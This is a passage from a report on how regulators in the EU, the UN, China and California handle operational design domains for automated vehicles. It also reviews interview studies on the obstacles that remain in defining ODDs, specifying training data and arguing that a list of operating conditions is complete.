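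In May 2026 the drafters' working group listed "ODD description taxonomy" among the items that the first versions had not addressed, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The same list includes remote assistance and connectivity, so the drafters seem to have postponed a taxonomy rather than rejected it. A second phase of work has begun, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that intermediate drafts are due by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029.

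Meanwhile, the group is writing guidance on how to define an ODD, but this guidance cannot create new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, objected to a sentence about new traffic behaviour because the ODD does not define traffic behaviour. The proposed replacement refers to traffic density and "dynamic element types", so ISO's vocabulary may be entering the guidance before anyone names the standard.

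China's voluntary standard GB/T 45312 specifies how to describe operating conditions. China also has a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate told a UN working party that the national rules build on the global draft but are more detailed.

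### California's permits

California grants permits for testing and then for commercial deployment, and new rules in 2026 opened both to heavy lorries. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the legal text, requires a manufacturer of lighter vehicles to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" when it applies for deployment using a state form, OL 321.

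"Throughout" is hard to check if the ODD is vague. Suppose the ODD includes light rain, and the company has driven 50,000 test miles but only 1,500 in rain, and perhaps none in rain at dusk. A shared list of attributes would let the DMV ask for the miles driven under each condition.

Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), also by a law firm, lists seven changes to a service, including a change to the days of operation, that require a permit modification with additional mileage, safety-case evidence and documents. The California DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions when public safety requires it, according to its announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. An authority can therefore narrow the conditions in which a vehicle runs,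 even though the manufacturer wrote the ODD.

The California DMV sometimes uses "ODD" as if it meant a place. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, heavy autonomous vehicles may not use local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, except when "accessing their operational design domain". On a strict reading of SAE's definition, a lorry on its way to its ODD is still outside it, so the automated system should not be driving. The DMV presumably means the main roads where the lorry will spend most of its time.

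### What each set of rules lists

| Rules | Conditions they mention | Where the ODD information goes |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | "pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited"; "physical separation" of opposing traffic; up to 130 km/h | To the approval authority, and under the 2026 proposal to other countries' authorities |
| EU 2022/1426, conditions the vehicle must recognise | "precipitation (rain, snow)"; "time of day"; "light intensity"; "Fog, mist"; "Road and lane markings"; "Road category"; "Geographical area (if applicable)" | Not a description, but a requirement on the vehicle |
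| EU 2022/1426, description by the manufacturer | "maximum speed of operation"; "road type"; countries or areas; "road conditions"; "environmental conditions" | To the approval authority, in the documentation package |
| UN global regulation (2026 draft) | Geographic limits; road type, road condition and speed limits; weather and lighting; other road users and traffic | Into the manufacturer's description of the ODD |
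| California, 2026 | Location, speed and weather, as limits that the DMV can impose; days of operation | To the DMV, with the permit application |

The United States has no federal rule to add to the table. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed fifteen possible chapters (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). One is devoted to roadworks, but no chapter title mentions the ODD.

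### One lorry, two applications

Suppose the manufacturer of the motorway system from the earlier examples installs it in a driverless lorry that runs between two depots. The ODD keeps its six conditions, including daylight, no roadworks and only light rain. The manufacturer wants approval in the EU and a permit in California.

For the EU, the company can apply under the hub-to-hub category with a fixed start and end point. It then has to add the countries and the route, and it needs evidence on traffic rules for every member state on that route. The six conditions leave out fog and lane markings, which are on the list of seven that the lorry must recognise, so the company has to set a limit for each. It also needs an explanation for the roadworks, because the regulation gives them as an example of something the vehicle may have to detect and respond to inside the ODD.

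The EU's list has no entry for wind, an odd omission given that lorries cross high bridges. ISO 34503 lists wind under its weather attributes, but a company that works from the seven conditions could easily forget it, and the authority might ask about it.

For California, the company has to replace the European route with Californian roads, keep the lorry off slow local streets except for access, and state the days of operation. The speed limit becomes about 62 mph, or 50 mph in rain, and the rainfall limit becomes a tenth of an inch an hour. The main expense is the evidence, because a heavy vehicle needs a million test miles before driverless deployment, at least 200,000 of them in California, according to Covington.

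European miles could count towards the rest. According to *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, in the trade publication CCJ, up to 400,000 miles from other jurisdictions count if the ODD there was comparable to California's and the company has equivalent safety data. (Covington's figures imply 400,000 for each of the two test stages.) A state has no ODD, so the comparison must be with the conditions on its roads. The company would have to argue, for instance, that a dry afternoon on a Spanish motorway resembles one in the Central Valley. If the company and the DMV described conditions using the same attributes, the company could sort its recorded miles by road type, speed, rain and light, and the DMV could check the result.

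A common form would save the company from regrouping and rewording its ODD, but it would not remove the differences in traffic law or the Californian mileage. The practical solution today is to keep one master ODD in ISO's structure and derive each application from it, which also reduces the risk of sending the two authorities contradictory versions.

### Should the law name a standard?

Regulators have some good reasons for leaving the form open. The EU regulation covers both self-parking cars and lorries that drive between hubs, and few attributes matter equally to both. The UN drafters had to write for countries that approve vehicles before sale and for countries that do not. Sidley explains that the safety-case approach gives each country some room to fit the rules into its own system. A manufacturer that must justify its description may also think harder about it than one that fills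 in a checklist.

Timing explains the EU's choice better than principle does. ISO published its standard in August 2023, a year after the EU regulation, so the Commission had no international standard to name. That explanation does not apply to the UN drafters, who finished their text almost three years after ISO did.

A law that refers to a particular edition can also become outdated, just as the driving-data labels still refer to the withdrawn British taxonomy. And ISO charges for its standards, so a small company or a city council would have to pay to find out what the law requires. These objections are weaker than they look, because the Commission already cites ISO standards in the same regulation. It gives ISO 7010 as an example for the signs on the device passengers use to call a remote operator, and a chapter of ISO 16505 for the cameras that show the operator the inside of the vehicle.

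The best argument for naming a standard is that a format with a compulsory default would settle in advance whether an ODD includes conditions it does not mention. If an approved ODD does not mention crosswinds, for example, the EU regulation has no general rule on whether the ODD includes storms. The manufacturer could claim before approval that storms are excluded, to avoid the tests, and the operator could later assume that they are included, to avoid cancelling the service.

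Suppliers have a further reason to want a common form of definition. In October 2026, Britain and its certification agency presented early thoughts on approving an automated driving system as a "separate technical unit", independently of any particular vehicle. The summary by GlobalAutoRegs lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments as benefits, and unclear legal responsibility and the withholding of information as difficulties. A Tier 1 supplier with such an approval could sell the same system to several manufacturers, each of which would have to understand an approved ODD it had not helped write.

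The law need not make one format compulsory. The European guidance already uses "acceptable means of compliance", which describe one accepted way to meet the regulation but allow others. The Commission could add ISO 34503 on those terms, specifying the edition and a default for any conditions a definition omits, and the UN group could do the same in its guidance. A company with an unusual vehicle could still use its own format but would have to explain why.

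## Have the standards removed the obstacles that practitioners reported?

The standards address some of the obstacles, but practice seems to have changed less. Companies now have a common format for an operational design domain (ODD) and a rule that its limits must be measurable. People who worked in the industry in 2024 and 2025 still described vague instructions, missing explanations and unwritten requirements.

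Three papers from early 2023 cannot show whether ISO 34503 removed the obstacles, because the standard only came out that August. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) and *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* are based on interviews with the same 19 people, held between December 2021 and April 2022. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with ten other people, who work on machine learning for critical systems in cars and telecommunications.

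Three studies are late enough to be more useful:

- Jakobsson and Rohacova (2024), in *Requirement representation for safety-critical and fairness aware automotive perception systems*, a master's thesis that Heyn co-supervised, interviewed ten people at a manufacturer, two of its suppliers and a research institute.
- Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people between September 2024 and February 2025 about the instructions for labelling training data. Knauss is a co-author.
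- Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 people between March and June 2025 about requirements that go out of date.

All three studies come from Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg and draw heavily on Swedish companies, so some people may have taken part in more than one. None is mainly about ODDs. They can show that a problem persists, but not how many companies use ISO 34503.

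### The common format and its users

The lack of a common format was the complaint that the Veoneer interviewees agreed on most. ISO 34503 and OpenODD now provide one.

The ten people in the 2024 thesis already used ODDs, mainly to narrow the problem and to tell developers what a component had to handle. But they wrote their requirements in ordinary language, in documents and spreadsheets. All followed ISO 26262, the standard on hazards caused by faulty electronics, and some named ISO standards on systems engineering and cybersecurity, but none named ISO 34503. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues give SAE J3016 as an example of a standard used for labelling, but not ISO 34503.

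One senior researcher quoted in the thesis was more positive about the ODD, saying that "all the companies know what it is". That may be true of the term, but in 2021 all the Veoneer interviewees accepted SAE's definition and still disagreed about what an ODD should contain.

Competing taxonomies also remain. *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, published three years after ISO 34503, calls the six PEGASUS layers the most widely adopted structured ODD model for scenario-based testing, though its own method builds on them. Brettin and colleagues mention work by Mendiboure and others that compares several taxonomies and combines them into a new joint one.

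The number of formats is also growing. Skoglund and colleagues published their ODD template five months after OpenODD 1.0.0. The template omits the permissive mode that OpenODD allows, so a company with a permissive ODD would have to rewrite that ODD before using the template.

### Volkswagen's programme

The most detailed public account of a manufacturer using OpenODD is a talk that Andreas Richter, who manages the ODD programme at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, gave at ASAM's technical seminar in Munich on 18 March 2026. *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026) describes the talk.

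Volkswagen is applying the format within MOIA America, its affiliate for autonomous mobility. The vehicle is the ID Buzz, a van with a level 4 driving system from another company, and tests are under way in Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin. The programme has several parts:

- **A taxonomy.** Volkswagen uses its own elaborated list of attributes, as OpenODD allows, and builds ODDs from modules.
- **Management tools.** These check the taxonomy and the modules, support several languages and connect to the software for writing scenarios and managing requirements.
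- **STIEF**, short for "scenario-accompanied, text-base, iterative evaluation of automated driving functions". Engineers can use it to preload scenario definitions by describing them in ordinary language.
- **Map analysis.** Software searches geographical data for new areas where the vehicles could operate, and generates difficult test routes.

Richter said that the industry is not always clear about the terms "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenarios", and that "we have to agree on the same terms". Confusing them can be expensive. Hamburg, for example, is a service area, a place where a company offers rides. If the company says that its ODD "is Hamburg", it is unclear whether its vehicles could also drive in Oslo. A list of the roads, weather and speeds the vehicles can handle would let the company compare them with conditions in Oslo, and it may find that only a few, such as snow,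 need more work.

He also said that using the ODD as a "single point of knowledge" ensures that manufacturers and authorities share definitions. This seems too strong, because an authority also needs Volkswagen's taxonomy to interpret the ODD.

When James (2023) introduced the programme in *Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles' approach to ODD definition*, the company hoped to launch a ride-pooling service with MOIA by 2025. A dedicated team at Volkswagen defines the ODD limits and uses them to evaluate possible service areas, according to *Data Analysis for Automated Driving* by the contractor 52°North. According to 52°North's *Analytics for Driving Automation Systems Service Areas*, the contractor built a map of the road network in 2024 and labelled it with attributes from the ODD taxonomy and calculated features such as curve radius and visibility range.

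The map's level of detail limits how precisely a company can define its ODD. *Data-driven discovery to understand Operational Domains and adapt Operational Design Domain definitions* (Richter, 2026) gives the example of data on whole roads versus data on single lanes. If the data show only that a road has faded markings somewhere, a company that needs clear markings has to exclude the whole road. With data for each lane, it could exclude only the lane with faded markings.

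The latest step is to compare the map with the ODD automatically. *Utilize geodata to shape the service of ADS using ASAM OpenODD* (Richter, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for 4 November, describes combining geographical data from several sources, translating them into the taxonomy and using the result to create current operational domains (CODs). Software then checks whether the roads suit the system, and some of the CODs become test cases for approval. Richter's company campaigns for common terms, but this use of "COD" is broader than ISO's, which covers only the conditions currently around the vehicle.

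In *From an idea to an implemented standard*, a conference summary from May 2025, Richter (2025) of Volkswagen wrote that people generally accept the ODD as essential but that it is "still a new concept without real best practice". OpenODD 1.0.0 had been released less than seven weeks earlier. Ten months later, Richter was still asking the industry to agree on basic terms.

Richter has an interest in saying this, since Volkswagen helped write OpenODD and has built tools around it. Iggulden's magazine was a media partner of the seminar. These accounts show that a large manufacturer can use the format, but they include no measurements of how much it gains, such as the number of misunderstandings the tools have prevented. The checking tool VeriODD is not clear evidence of a second user, because Rafie and colleagues started from a 2022 paper that Richter co-wrote.

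### Vague terms in training data and labels

ISO's requirement for objective measurement works well against vague phrases like "good weather", but it is less help to suppliers who have to collect training data. One person interviewed by Heyn, Knauss and colleagues had been told to gather data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. A shared taxonomy would at least name the conditions and set limits for them.

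Another interviewee asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. An ODD specifies which conditions the system must handle, but not how often each should appear in the data. The supplier in the motorway example could collect 100,000 images with either 100 or 30,000 of them in light rain, and both sets would match the same ODD. Six of the ten interviewees said that requirements on variety or criteria for completeness were missing.

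Practitioners seem to consider this important. At a workshop with 25 people from industry, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues asked participants to vote on the topics that mattered most when specifying data. Data selection came first, with about six of the 46 votes, and data variation second, with about five, though these are small numbers. The researchers also found that companies have no common way of measuring variation.

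People who label images have to decide whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, according to Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues. They may also disagree about what it means to mark only the visible part of an object. A taxonomy of operating conditions is not meant to settle these questions, but the answers affect the ODD. If a motorway ODD excludes pedestrians, the software needs a rule for whether a worker on the hard shoulder counts as one.

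A quality expert in that study thought it impossible to write unambiguous labelling instructions because images are ambiguous. Another interviewee pointed out that guidelines cannot be both concise and detailed enough to cover every case. To address this problem, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, including Heyn and Knauss, have since proposed a way of writing labelling requirements in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025).

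### Why nobody can show that a list is complete

A default for omitted attributes makes an ODD complete only relative to a given list of attributes, which is less than the Veoneer focus group wanted. Showing that the list itself is complete is probably impossible. Simon Burton, then responsible for vehicle systems safety at Bosch, explains in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020) that automated vehicles operate in an "open context", an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex and unpredictable, or because it keeps changing. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* also notes that new attributes may emerge over time.

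An engineer cannot show that a list of everything that can affect the vehicle is complete, because it can only be compared with other lists, which may have the same gaps. An engineer who checked a list of road users against every published one in 2010 would probably have found nothing missing, but none of them would have included electric scooters for hire.

Burton adds that people may know about a condition without realising that it affects the vehicle. For example, people know that some lorries have pictures on their sides, but they may not foresee that a camera could mistake a picture of a cyclist for a real one.

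One response is to write a longer list. According to Shakeri's review of the literature, Koopman and Fratrik stressed the importance of defining the operating environment and proposed a comprehensive list of factors, including terrain and environmental conditions. Such a list helps a company find omissions it would miss working alone. But checking every item shows only that the company's ODD covers the factors Koopman and Fratrik thought of.

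Another response is to search more carefully. In *From Abstract to Action*, Hillen, Reich and colleagues (2026) adapted the ISO 34503 taxonomy for a hazard analysis of a delivery vehicle at urban junctions. They used guide questions to refine its general attributes and found critical elements that the general taxonomy had missed. Industry experts said that the adapted version gave the search a better structure. The researchers tested their own method in a single case, and they accept that it cannot guarantee complete coverage. Still, the result suggests that a company should not use the ISO taxonomy without adapting it.

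### A million combinations from ten attributes

Even a complete list would leave the problem of combinations. Suppose an ODD had only ten attributes, such as rain, light and road type, with four possible values each. The number of combinations would be:

```
4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576
```

Recording each combination once for 20 seconds would take 243 days of continuous driving, and recording each one ten times would take more than six and a half years. An eleventh attribute with four values would raise the number of combinations to 4,194,304, and ISO's taxonomy has far more than eleven attributes.

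Engineers can reduce the work by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten attributes with four values each have 720 such pairs. Each recording shows 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen recordings could cover them all. These would include low sun with snow, but not necessarily low sun with a wet road and a white lorry ahead. Covering every group of three values would mean 7,680 combinations. Training software also takes many more examples than an engineer needs for a checklist.

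A missing attribute does not show up in such counts. Suppose the pictures on lorries were the forgotten eleventh attribute, with four kinds, and the test drives included only plain lorries. The supplier could record all 1,048,576 combinations of the other ten attributes and report full coverage, and nothing in the recordings would reveal that it had covered only a quarter of the real total.

The division into values also requires judgement. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, one interviewee asked how to define coverage for children crossing a road. It could be defined by factors such as the child's size in the image and the surrounding conditions, and the interviewee wanted enough variety as well as enough children. Another interviewee said that pictures of animals were hard to find.

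### Arguing for safety without a complete list

A company can argue that it needs to cover only likely or dangerous conditions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) takes this view, reasoning that nobody can test every conceivable scenario, so testers should select scenarios for the risks likely to occur in a given ODD. Waymo, a robotaxi company, has an obvious interest in a standard of proof it can meet, but it is hard to see what else a developer could do.

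This approach requires data on exposure, meaning how often vehicles meet each condition. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), researchers in the PEGASUS project estimated the probability of the environmental conditions that trigger hazards. Multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions can give the wrong probability for a combination. If a car spends 5% of its time in low sun and 2% on snow, multiplying gives 0.1% for both together. But in Sweden the sun is often low when there is snow on the road, so the true figure is probably higher.

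Exposure data are weakest for conditions that nobody has seen. If an event happens at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is:

```
P(none in n hours) = e^(−r·n)
0.05 = e^(−r·n)   →   r ≈ 3/n
```

If a fleet drives 300,000 hours without meeting an unlisted condition, its operator can therefore be 95% confident that such conditions occur less than once in 100,000 hours. This assumes that the driving was typical and that somebody would have noticed the condition. By the same method, a company would need to drive almost two billion kilometres without a fatal crash to show that its system drives at least 661 million kilometres between fatal crashes, the average for German motorways. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) also notes that quantifying and validating how often incidents occur takes significant effort, especially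 for complex designs.

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Its aim is to make the unknown hazardous group as small as possible, while allowing for some scenarios to remain unknown. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Two companies could therefore follow it and stop searching for hazardous scenarios at different points.

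The list of operating conditions matters less if a vehicle can stop safely whenever it gets into difficulty, but the vehicle must first detect the difficulty. An ODD monitor checks only the attributes it was given. A cyclist painted on the side of a lorry could confuse the perception software while rain, light and road type all stay within their limits. To catch this, the vehicle would need another monitor that detects when the perception software is unreliable.

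Such monitors are difficult to specify. Five of the people interviewed by Heyn, Knauss and colleagues had trouble defining what to measure, and one said that nobody knew which confidence score was good enough. A monitor can also reject correct detections, and car computers have little spare capacity to run one. One interviewee objected to moving all responsibility for safety from the trained model to its monitor.

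Developers could narrow the ODD to reduce surprises inside it, but Burton warns against too many restrictions. A limit on light, for example, requires the car to measure light continuously and may make it hand control to the driver more often, which is risky. So overcautious ODDs, which seemed the least worrying of the Veoneer complaints, can also make a level 3 car less safe.

Burton's preferred solution is monitoring in the field. A developer starts with a restricted set of scenarios that it can handle with high confidence, then widens the ODD as continued validation raises that confidence. Interviewee K's team at Veoneer worked in a similar way. The approach is sensible, but it reveals an unlisted condition only after a vehicle has encountered it, and someone then has to share that information.

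Practice seems weakest at the last step. Saeeda and Abraham found that software updates outpace the checks and documents that should accompany them, so the written requirements no longer match what the system does. They call this "requirements debt". An ODD could easily become outdated in the same way if engineers retrain the software after an incident but leave the ODD unchanged.

Exposure data, fallback and field monitoring can together support a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they do not show that the list is complete. Such a claim is probably the best anyone can do, though it requires agreement on how much risk is acceptable, and people in the 2024 thesis were still asking that question.

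### Assumptions that companies keep to themselves

The clauses on external requirements in ISO/TS 5083 date from April 2025. The last interviews ended two months later, so the interviews cannot show whether the clauses work, but they do suggest what could prevent the clauses from working.

Jakobsson and Rohacova found that companies share information on a need-to-know basis, and that suppliers further down the chain receive less of it. A supplier whose software needs particular hardware from another supplier sends the request through the manufacturer. The companies then review the request in joint meetings, using a "huge Excel sheet" that marks each requirement as accepted, rejected or in need of discussion. A person familiar with the process called it "super cumbersome".

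An interviewee who worked with annotation could not trace labelling instructions back to what the manufacturer wanted, but doubted that this mattered much because no client had asked for traceability. When the students sent their findings to the interviewees, only three replied, and most of those disagreed that traceability was a problem.

Confidentiality also hampers attempts at a solution. The thesis was part of a Swedish research project developing a shared language for manufacturers and suppliers. Participants at a workshop said they needed a common language to define one. Companies were also reluctant to reveal how their systems were built, and the shared language was not ready in time for the students to test it. *Requirements Representations in Machine Learning-Based Automotive Perception Systems Development for Multi-party Collaboration* (Saeeda, Rohacova and colleagues, 2025), the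 published version of the study, still suggests that a shared language could help, but the evidence is mostly that interviewees liked the idea.

Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues trace part of the problem to conventional supply chains and purchasing policies, and conclude that companies need new kinds of contract with more transparency and shared responsibility. That seems right, because even if a standard provides a place to record assumptions such as "there are no pedestrians", a supplier that regards its assumptions as trade secrets will not record them there.

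When a system that used to detect pedestrians starts to predict where they will walk, people begin to expect a certain accuracy and reaction time. Saeeda and Abraham found that these expectations may never be written into the requirements, which leaves testers without a criterion to test against.

### Developers and the people who write requirements

ISO 34503 requires the developer to write the ODD, but the developer is a company, so its camera engineers may still have no part in the writing.

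It is unclear how many practitioners see this as a fault. The 2024 interviewees said that having a dedicated person or team for contact with other companies worked well because it let developers concentrate on development. The three who answered the follow-up survey had mixed views on this arrangement. A technical specialist thought that developers should know the limits of their own component very well but also be aware of the wider system.

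In an earlier interview from *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, someone who writes system requirements explained that developers have to translate them into a required accuracy for the data, and that with so many translations "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) also lists specifying traceable requirements among the most significant challenges in making such systems safe.

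Modules could help here. The plan for Richter's ODD workshop with experts from the tool makers AVL, dSPACE and Applied Intuition included assembling one joint specification from parts written by many teams. A camera team could then add its own module on low sun. The format allows this, but managers still have to ask the camera team for the module.

### What is still in the way

| Obstacle | Available since 2023 | Main thing still in the way |
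|---|---|---|
| No common format | ISO 34503, OpenODD | Low or undocumented adoption, competing taxonomies |
| Vague terms | Measurable limits for operating conditions | No agreed rules for labels or for the mix of training data |
| No argument for completeness | A default for attributes that the ODD omits | Proof is impossible, and companies lack an agreed level of remaining risk |
| Undocumented assumptions | Clauses on external requirements in ISO/TS 5083 | Confidentiality, contracts and outdated documents |
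| Developers left out | Modules that several teams can write | How companies organise the work |

Only the obstacles in the second and third rows still involve missing standards, and no standard could provide the proof of completeness. The last two rows describe process problems, which another taxonomy would not solve.

Price probably explains little of the low adoption. Everyone in the 2024 thesis followed ISO 26262, which ISO also sells, and OpenODD and the British guide to ISO 34503 are free. Price may matter more to a small labelling company, but the interviewees complained about other things.

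Time is a better explanation, because ISO 34503 was less than two years old when the last interviews ended, and a car project that began before 2023 had little reason to rewrite its documents. Differing interpretations may also be slowing progress. Iggulden reports that speakers at ASAM's 2026 seminar blamed fragmentation on inconsistent readings of ASAM's specifications. The seminar also covered ASAM's work with SAE on J3259, the planned American taxonomy, which could reduce or increase the number of competing lists.

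The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. Most of the academic interviews come from one research network, whose members also propose remedies, and employees of Volvo Cars, Zenseact and Kognic co-wrote some of the papers. Saeeda and Abraham describe their sample as 13 companies, but they name only 11 in their list of interviewees, one of which makes railway equipment. Almost everything known about the daily use of OpenODD in industry comes from Volkswagen and its partners.
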